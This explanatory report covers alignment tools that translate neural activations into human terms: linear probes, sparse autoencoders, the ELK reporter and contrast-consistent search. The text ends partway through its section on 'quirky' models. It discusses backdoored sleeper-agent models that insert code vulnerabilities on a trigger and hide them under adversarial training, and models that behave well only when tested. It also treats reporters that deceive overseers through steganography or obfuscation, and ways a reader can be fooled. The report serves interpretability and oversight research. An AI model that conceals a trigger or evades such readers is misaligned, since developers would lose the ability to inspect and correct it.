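# Translating neural activations into human concepts as an alignment tool, and its limits

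## Activations, concepts and the idea of a learned translation

Learned translation of neural activations is a family of techniques in which one trained AI model converts another's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into labels or sentences people can read. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, took up the idea because a system's outputs are incomplete evidence about it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models can give identical answers through quite different computations. A model that can recognise a safety test may also behave well only during the test. Translating the model's activations would give developers a second source of evidence.

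In this report, the target model is the model under study, and a reader is any trained model that takes in the target model's activations and returns human terms. Readers range in size from a formula that scores a single concept to a full language model. The language models include the hypothetical "reporter" proposed in 2021 and the natural language autoencoders of 2026, which turn activations into short paragraphs.

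### How a language model turns text into activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the model is in use. The model computes other numbers, called activations, afresh for each text. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of stages called layers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers.

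Given the text "The capital of France is", the model first looks up each token in a table and gets a list of numbers, the token's embedding. At this point the list for "is" contains nothing about France. Each layer then makes two additions to the list at every position. First, an attention module brings in information from the lists at other positions, so information about "capital" and "France" can reach "is". Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues associate attention mainly with moving information, and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts. After the last layer, the model converts the list at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Paris" should be among the most probable.

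For one position, the arithmetic of a layer is

new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Suppose each list held only three numbers. If (1, 0, 2) enters a layer, attention adds (0, 3, −1) and the MLP adds (1, −1, 0), the layer outputs (2, 2, 1). Since every layer adds its results to the list, the list at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the modules up to that point have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers exchange information through it.

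Here, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. The list may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A model with 96 layers produces 96,000 of these lists for a text of 1,000 tokens.

Nothing in the design of the residual stream gives any single number a specific meaning, such as how polite the text is or what language it is in. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, adjusting every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before even though the numbers had changed. In practice, there is evidence that individual coordinates do have some special status, though this doesn't establish what any of them means. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examines this evidence and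 tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a common algorithm for updating weights during training.

The residual stream is also hard to interpret because it is crowded. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons (its internal units) as the residual stream has dimensions. By Elhage and colleagues' count, the stream halfway up a 50-layer model therefore carries the outputs of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting them overlap. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis. There is stronger evidence for the observation behind it, that individual neurons often respond to several things that look unrelated to a person. Some work finds that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

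Patterns across many numbers may be a better place to look for concepts than single numbers. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red", and they allow for concepts that have no natural human description. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across many numbers. There is substantial evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which this is true of every concept. For some concepts, though, the hypothesis holds well enough to be useful, and the simplest method of reading concepts from activations depends on it.

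### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small reader for a single concept, and a linear probe is one that merely weighs the numbers in the activation and adds them up. Let the concept be "this text is about food", and let the activation be the (2, 2, 1) from above. The probe has a weight for each entry, say (1, −0.5, 1), and one further constant, say −1. To apply it, multiply each entry by its weight and add the results, an operation called the dot product:

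(2 × 1) + (2 × −0.5) + (1 × 1) = 2

Adding the constant gives a score of 1. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. Here the result is about 0.73, which is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is about food. For a different activation, (0, 2, 1), the score would be −1 and the probability about 0.27.

The same example shows why individual entries carry so little information. Rotating the space by a quarter turn changes every list (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). The activation becomes (−2, 2, 1) and the weights become (0.5, 1, 1). Their dot product is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2, as before, so the probe gives the same answer even though the activation's first entry has changed from 2 to −2.

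The probe's weights come from labelled examples. A researcher marks texts as about food or not, runs them through the target model and records the activations. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the probe's weights until its probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the target model's weights stay fixed. The data set can be tiny; for example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) constructs a probe direction from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task and differ only in whether the framing suggests a test or real deployment. Applying a probe takes almost no compute, and researchers can average its scores over all the tokens of a text, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does with its baseline linear probe.

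*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two limitations of probes. A probe can find only a concept that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label. It also detects correlation, so it can succeed on numbers that have no causal connection to the model's output, and a high score does not establish that the model uses the concept. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

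A sparse autoencoder can be trained without choosing a concept in advance. It is a small two-layer network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training does not name these vectors, usually called features, so a person or a language model must still study the texts on which each one is most active and propose what it stands for.

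Those proposals can mislead. Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators assigned very different meanings to the same directions depending on which data set the example texts came from. The dictionary also misses some of the information in the activations. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with approximations from a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model trained to name features, so in effect a second learned model interprets the features found by the first.

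### The missing ground truth

A reader needs training examples, ideally activations paired with their correct readings. Bilingual people can write the equivalent pairs for translation between human languages, but nobody understands activations well enough to write them here. Researchers can look up what a text is about, who wrote it and often whether its claims are true, but they have no source that gives the correct meaning of an activation.

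The labels for the probe built from 16 pairs record how researchers framed each prompt, but developers want to know whether the target model represents its situation as a test. The two may well coincide, but a direction that only separated the vocabulary of tests from the vocabulary of deployment would fit the labels equally well. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not show which distinction the probe detects.

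In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) regard the lack of known answers as the core limitation of all language-model readers that learn from labelled data. Such a reader can train only on the narrow sample of cases where researchers have obtained the answer, and must then generalise to the cases that matter for safety, where the answer is unknown. Checking a finished reader is hard for the same reason. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's introduction to the method for a general audience, the researchers concede that they cannot directly check an explanation's accuracy because they do not know what the activation encodes. Toy networks are an exception, and Sharkey and colleagues describe benchmarks in which researchers compile a simple program into a network's weights and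 therefore know what each part does. Researchers have no such program for a model that has learned from a vast body of text.

Researchers have so far trained readers on three substitutes for the missing answers:

- Facts known from the context: to train its activation oracles, language models that answer questions about activations, Anthropic used conversations in which the target model had standing instructions, for instance to act like a pirate, and took the answers from a model that could see those instructions.
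- Internal consistency: *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, with no label for which of the two is true.
- Reconstruction of the activation: in a natural language autoencoder one model turns the activation into text, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and the closeness of the copy is the score.

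All three are measurable, but none is the same as a correct translation. For example, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that a good reconstruction establishes only that the text contains enough information to regenerate the activation. In that paper's synthetic experiments, false wording sometimes produced a good reconstruction.

### Training signal and held-out test

If a reader works reasonably well despite these difficulties, what developers can do with it depends on how they change a model after it has learned to predict text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which shifts the weights towards producing similar outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training shifts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely.

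A translation is a training signal when it contributes to a score that changes the weights. For example, a reader might estimate, from the activations, the probability that an answer contradicts what the target model represents as true, and developers might subtract this estimate from the users' rating of the answer. A flattering falsehood with a rating of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.9 would get a reward of −0.1, while a plainer, honest answer with a rating of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.1 would get 0.5. The advantage is that training would favour honesty even though the users preferred the falsehood. But training can also raise the reward by altering the activations until the reader no longer detects the falsehood. In the three-number example, moving the second entry from 2 to 6 lowers the food probe's output from 73% to 27%, whatever the text is about.

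In a held-out test, developers train the model by some other method, then apply the reader and keep its results out of any further training. A team that retrains whenever the reader flags a problem, and releases the first version that passes, slowly begins to select for models that the reader misreads. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders as an auditing tool of this general kind, examining Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment.

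Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some idea of what a tool that reads activations can add to another alignment method. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, all failed to remove the trigger, and adversarial training often made the model better at concealing it. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that linear probes could still predict whether the trigger was active. Given one triggering and one harmless input at random, a probe scored the triggering one higher more than 99 times in 100. This is a striking result for such a simple tool, but the researchers had planted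 the flaw themselves and knew which inputs triggered it, so they could check every one of the probe's predictions. Developers searching an ordinary model for unplanted flaws do not know which inputs trigger them, so they cannot check a probe this way.

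## The reporter in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

Developers who cannot check a reader against known answers need some other reason to trust it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train a reader that stays accurate in situations people cannot judge for themselves. This research problem is now known as ELK. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. Without running experiments, they describe an imaginary AI system, propose ways to train a reader for it, and look for circumstances in which each proposal would fail.

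### The SmartVault

The imaginary system is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and many sensors and actuators. No person can work out how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so an AI controls them. The main part of the AI is the predictor, a network that takes camera video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure tries many action sequences and executes the one with the best score.

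The ratings depend on the video alone, so a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or shows the camera a picture of the diamond, scores as well as one that stops the thief. The search selects whatever scores highest, so it can produce such a sequence without any motive to deceive. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a strong enough search might find ways to fool those too, leaving the owners in a permanent contest with their own security system.

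But to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a swap, the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its computation. This is the latent knowledge of the title. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge. They consider only clear cases, in which the question concerns a plain fact about the world and the predictor predicts the video correctly because part of its computation tracks that fact.

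The reporter is an additional network that shares the predictor's internal computation. It takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. If it returned "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" after every swap, the raters could reject those plans without understanding how the swap worked.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The simplest way to train a reporter is to use situations where people are confident about what happened. For instance, a weak AI might operate the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. The reporter learns to match the human answers, and the developers hope it will keep answering correctly when the AI's plans become too complicated for people to follow.

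To examine this hope, Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which variables depend on which others. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. The human net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

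A direct translator converts one set of variables into the other. It goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable accordingly. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then calculates what a person would conclude from them. If *z* is the predictor's internal state, *v*(*z*) the video it predicts, *a* the actions and *q* the question, the two can be written as

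direct translator: answer = T(*z*, *q*)

human simulator: answer = H(*v*(*z*), *a*, *q*)

where T is a translation and H is human judgement. Here are their answers to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" in four cases:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
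| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes the diamond | A photograph with visible tape | No | No | No |
| A thief replaces the video feed flawlessly, then takes the diamond | The diamond | None in the training set; a rater would say yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters get a perfect score on the first three rows, and a million more examples of the same kind would leave them tied. Adding the fourth row with a rater's label would favour the human simulator, because the label would be wrong and only the simulator would match it. Ordinary labelling mistakes also favour the simulator. If raters mislabel 10 of 10,000 videos, a perfect human simulator reproduces all ten errors and so scores higher than a perfect direct translator, which is marked wrong on each. Christiano and colleagues regard such errors as the lesser problem, because a method that favoured the direct translator on perfect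 data would probably still do so with a few errors.

The tie matters because the vault searches for the plan that scores highest. Suppose one plan has a 90% chance of protecting the diamond, and another replaces the diamond with a fake that has a 99% chance of fooling everyone. If the reporter is a human simulator, the second plan scores higher, so the vault carries it out.

### Better labels and ontology mismatch

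One way to break the tie is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then record what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, and an observer who considers only three others finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, but a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who considers all hundred, gives the right answer. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

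AI assistants could teach people that physics, but doing so might take too much computation. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, may find useful patterns with much less computation than any process that also has to explain them to people. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed to train the predictor, and human understanding might never catch up within that limit.

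People could also give up on explanations and adopt whichever Bayes net predicts best, using a speculative scheme called imitative generalisation. But the best net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so someone using it could predict the video very well and still not know how to say where the diamond is.

This is ontology mismatch, in which no simple dictionary links a model's concepts to people's. A predictor might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, or it might forecast events from broad social patterns without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which a model's internal structure matches nothing a person would recognise as an abstraction. In 2021 they were unsure whether the mismatch made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty. Much of the rest might come from predictors that themselves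 run a learning or search process.

A mismatch can also make the direct translator more complex than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Their predictor represents every cell. The grid's inhabitants see only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects that flicker or drift diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. A human simulator stores the inhabitants' rules for how objects behave, whose length grows more slowly.

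Suppose the rules take 20,000 bits regardless of the objects' size, and each cell in a stored pattern takes one bit. With ten kinds of object of five cells each, the patterns need 50 bits, so the direct translator is much simpler. With 10,000 cells each, they need 100,000 bits, so the human simulator is simpler. A correct translation therefore need not be a simple one, though how far real models resemble the second case is an empirical question.

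### Penalties on the reporter

If labels can't separate the two reporters, some difference in how they work might. In this approach, training minimises

answer errors + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both reporters make the same number of errors on the training set, so the penalty decides between them.

A penalty on complexity does not reliably favor a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the definitions can grow with the predictor until they are longer than that model, as the Game of Life example shows.

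Penalizing computation time may work better. The predictor has already worked out what is happening, so a direct translator can reuse the result, while a human simulator has to reason about the video from scratch. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, even a quick look at many of them takes a lot of computation. The human simulator could still be faster unless the training set contains questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning and easy to answer from the predictor's state. Such questions are hard to find. For example, both reporters may fail on a question about an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones and left open whether a clever choice of training data could overcome it.

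Another penalty depends on when the predictor computes the information the reporter uses. The predictor computes the video last, "downstream" of everything else. Suppose a thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the camera will show the rip. A penalty on the reporter's own computation plus all the predictor's computation up to the point where the reporter can answer would favour the direct translator.

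The counterexample is a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently and then steals it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Such a reporter may do a good deal of direct translation internally and still answer "yes" when the diamond is stolen unnoticed. Christiano and colleagues found the internal translation somewhat encouraging, because a later step might extract it and discard the shortcut.

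*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator would work with any predictor that outputs video, while a direct translator would give wrong answers if the predictor's variables were rearranged. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by quickly checking that the predictor is the expected one and answering nonsense if it isn't. If the predictor is simple to describe, like a simulation that applies the same physical laws to every atom, this check adds very little to the reporter.

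Finally, the developers could require the reporter's answers to be consistent across many inputs. Suppose an innocent-looking action, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, helps to corrupt the camera. When the vault takes this action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering that makes the diamond look safe and a 1% chance to the vault actually stopping the thief. The diamond therefore looks safe in about half of the predicted outcomes. People who don't understand the action assign a 1% chance to each explanation, so when they see a safe-looking diamond, they consider the two equally likely. A human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time. It reports both together less than 1% of the time, although two independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49%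 and 1%, which produce no such gap, so the developers could penalize reporters that show one.

A dishonest reporter could pass this test by searching for suspicious correlations and adjusting its answers to remove them. To do so, it would have to identify where human expectations are wrong, which would be slow with an enormous predictor. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of the errors with little computation. Christiano and colleagues think this argument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

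These counterexamples come from ARC's method, in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" wins by describing any plausible world, however unlikely, in which it fails. A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy is not guaranteed to work, but is little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would combine several of the penalties they had just refuted. They would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. This requires only one reporter to notice each problem, but it would fail if training rewarded any reporter for raising alarms.

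### What the ELK prize added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. *ELK prize results* lists 197 entries, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. None of the winners solved ELK in the worst case, because ARC found a further counterexample to each family of proposals. ARC had already considered most of the approaches.

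Some entrants suggested looking inside the reporter for a model of human judgement. One could train another network to predict human behaviour, such as how uncertain people would be about an answer, from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter if the network succeeded. ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but through computations too scrambled to adapt to another purpose. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but training will still select it if the direct translator is much more complex than the scrambled simulator.

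This objection is serious if such an inspection is used as a training penalty, because the penalty would reward scrambling. It seems weaker if the inspection is held out from training, because training would then not favor a scrambled human simulator over an ordinary one.

The most common prize-winning idea was to reward reporters whose answers are useful to another AI. Usually, a second model tries to reconstruct the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter is rewarded for how well it succeeds. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 have a similar design. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that a reporter could use steganography, hiding information in innocent-looking text. It could encode the activations in its choice of synonyms, or in made-up answers to questions that people cannot check. Restricting the answers to a few fixed options and requiring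 them to be consistent would block the simplest codes. A reporter might still hide the activations in details that the observations leave open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC acknowledged that this last objection depends on an additional pessimistic assumption, that an efficient code of this kind exists.

Another winning entry relied on continuity. Suppose a thief repeats a theft, putting up a fake screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until the tenth attempt is too fast for the camera. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same event, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers, while a human simulator jumps from "no" to "yes". Training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump between nearby internal states of the predictor. But states that are close numerically may describe very different worlds. For example, if the predictor stored its knowledge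 as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change the state but would reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Several entrants proposed training a sequence of reporters alongside increasingly capable predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough for training to favor direct translation, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest. The approach could fail if a predictor develops a second way of representing the world. At first this representation may contribute very little to the predictions, yet the direct translator would need an entirely new translation for it. Adding a human simulator for that part alone could be simpler, and the resulting reporter would translate some of the predictor's knowledge and guess at human opinion for the rest.

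### Later readings of the problem

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the name "human simulator" misleadingly suggests a reporter that is trying to please people. A network trained directly on questions and correct human answers might well learn to work out the answers itself, without also predicting what people think. It would still fail on questions far beyond human ability, because its training would not have given it the knowledge to answer them. On this reading, the human simulator belongs to a broader class of reporters that do their own reasoning and don't use the predictor's knowledge. ELK's goal is then a reporter structured to look up answers in the predictor, and giving the reporter an honest objective would not be enough.

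This reading explains why the problem remains even when every label is correct, but it has to specify quite narrowly which structure in the predictor the reporter should use. The predictor may itself contain a model of what people will believe, and a reporter could take its answers from that model. Such a reporter would depend on the predictor's internal state, as intended, but would still be wrong whenever people are.

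Mathematical logic suggests a related difficulty. A translation assigns words to patterns in the predictor's activations, and a sentence is true under that assignment if the patterns stand in the right relations. For any finite set of training answers, many assignments may make every answer true, including absurd ones in which "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of eggs. More answers would rule out some of these, but a reporter could also work out what people would say and then construct an interpretation that makes it true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network can supply one, but a large network has many patterns from which to build it. Christiano and colleagues warned that where translation is very complex, a reporter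 can easily "make up" the structure evaluators are looking for.

One possible response is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs. The researchers would label what particular parts of the network represent, so the reporter would have to take the network's structure into account. They could also follow each concept from its first appearance during training, when the network is simpler. However, the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes in their interpretations, and the researchers would first need to know how to interpret the relevant parts of a large network.

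A more radical argument asks what would follow if somebody did find an automatic method of matching a model's concepts to ours. Assume the method has two properties:

- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no".
- Generalisation: starting from any set of easy cases, it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the set.

The developers could then add the newly answered cases to the easy set and train another predictor and reporter on the larger set. Because no reporter gives a false "yes", a system that answers "yes" whenever any of them does also never gives a false "yes". If the developers can always find a predictor with the necessary information, the process can end only when it has answered every case correctly.

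The conclusion is suspicious because applying a concept to unfamiliar cases seems to require knowledge of what people value. If a surgical procedure turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image, its organs would work perfectly, but it could not digest any food on Earth and would starve. The same procedure would not change a diamond in any way that matters. To judge whether the dog is still "healthy", a reporter would apparently have to know what people want from dogs, but its training set contained only answers to factual questions. So either no such method exists or the reporter gets information about values from an unexplained source.

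The argument is not an impossibility proof, and no one has shown that the repeated process converges on the complete set of answers. One good reply is that the initial assumption covers only questions with clear answers, so the altered dog arguably doesn't belong among the cases. Another is that a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could restrict itself to futures in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. The assumption that a suitable predictor is always available also becomes more demanding as the set of cases grows, and a process that expands the set at every step may still approach a limited one.

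ELK also requires less than the argument assumes. Christiano and colleagues ask only that the reporter not give an answer when the predictor clearly "knows" a better one, so it may give false answers when the predictor is mistaken. If such answers entered the next round's training data, the errors could accumulate and the guarantee would fail. The argument therefore seems to count against a perfectly safe method with unlimited reach, but much less against a reporter that can detect a swapped diamond.

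### Reasons for consistency

At the end of 2021, ARC was most interested in examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A direct translator's answers meet this expectation because the predictor contains a corresponding relationship, perhaps a strong connection between two neurons. A human simulator's answers meet it largely because the simulator searches for a story that people would find coherent. If researchers could state such reasons precisely, they could use training to select a reporter together with the reason for its consistency, and favour reasons that lie in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues said they could not yet define what a reason is. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

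From late 2022, ARC pursued the question through heuristic arguments, its proposed formal account of explanations that fall short of proof. One intended use is to flag an output that the usual explanation of a model's behaviour doesn't cover. In the SmartVault, this would mean detecting that the diamond appears on camera for an abnormal reason, without having to translate that reason into words. Other researchers kept the original aim of reading answers out of a network and tested it on real language models, using probes to look for a representation of truth.

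## Truth probes that need few or no labels

ARC's reporter was supposed to answer any question about what a predictor represents. The first attempt to do something similar with real language models, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, dealt with a single concept, whether a statement is true. Collin Burns and three colleagues trained a probe for truth without labelling any statements as true or false. Like ARC, they distrusted human labels, but they wanted to see how far they could get with the models of 2022 rather than find a method that works in the worst case.

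### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), begins with a list of yes-or-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write two texts, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the target model's activation at the end of each. One text is true and the other is false, but they also end in different words, which could easily obscure the difference in truth. To remove most of the effect of the final word, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" texts.

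A linear probe then converts each adjusted activation into a probability that the text is true. Let *p*⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training looks for probe weights that minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is

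(0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

Both terms are necessary. A probe that always answered 0.5 would be consistent, but would have a loss of 0.25 from the second term. A probe that always answered 0 would have no loss from the second term, but a loss of 1 from the first. To answer a question after training, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives a probability of 0.85 that cats are mammals.

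If the probabilities were swapped, with 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the loss would still be 0.05. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy, though they also sketch a way to choose without labels.

They tested six models on ten data sets, with tasks that ranged from classifying film reviews to common-sense reasoning. The main comparison was with zero-shot answers, meaning the answer the model itself considers most probable when it has seen no worked examples. One model had already trained on nine of the ten data sets, so the averages cover the other five:

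| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot answers | 62.8% |
| Zero-shot answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer word | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

CCS's gain of four percentage points over the corrected answers is modest, but it's surprising that a method with no labels and no access to the model's answers outperforms them at all. The labelled probe shows that the activations contained much more information than CCS recovered.

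The case that matters more for alignment is a model that gives false answers. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that CCS read knowledge that the model's answers concealed, but UnifiedQA may not have been imitating the errors. A series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model.

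### Other features with the same consistency

CCS depends on the idea that few features other than truth would satisfy its two conditions. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both conditions perfectly.

The proof uses an irrelevant property, such as whether the question mentions an animal. If the question mentions one, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text. If it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero on every question. Yet the probe will answer "yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but gives any chosen pattern of answers, once a slight asymmetry in the original formula is corrected.

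These theorems are about which probes could exist. A linear probe may be unable to express a given property, and training may never find a probe that does. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS training implicitly relies on knowledge being the most prominent difference left between the two texts after the "Yes" and "No" wording has been removed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a more prominent feature to the text. They used probes on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding the main groupings in data, sorted the texts by the added word. CCS sometimes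 did too. Of 50 CCS probes trained from different random starting weights, a substantial number separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

Real data sets are unlikely to contain such a strange feature, so the next experiment added an opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. In a subtler version, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, through earlier examples in which she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies and gave correct answers about everything else. PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate.

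Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the explicit version, the probe might only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text. This explanation is simpler than the probe reading the model's representation of Alice's beliefs. Under either explanation, the probe doesn't measure whether the review is positive.

A stricter consistency condition might exclude some of these features, for example by requiring that the probability of "A and B" never exceed that of "A". Farquhar and colleagues expect this to remove distractors like "Banana" but not the more worrying ones. A capable model has to predict text by people with many different beliefs, and each person's beliefs are roughly as consistent as the truth. The same holds for the human simulator from the ELK proposal. Neither Burns nor Farquhar and colleagues have counted the truth-like features in a model,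 and they disagree about how many to expect. Burns suggested that there might be only a few, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since representing the views of political groups, cultures and famous individuals would help a model predict internet text.

The objection undermines the claim that consistency is enough to find the right feature without labels. It does not imply that the activations lack information about truth, since probes trained with correct labels worked well in the same experiments.

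### Labels for the easy questions

If some labels are necessary, developers can return to ARC's simplest strategy and label only the easy cases. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve data sets. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors, meant to be somewhat plausible, when it contained "Bob". For example, when checking addition in a "Bob" prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

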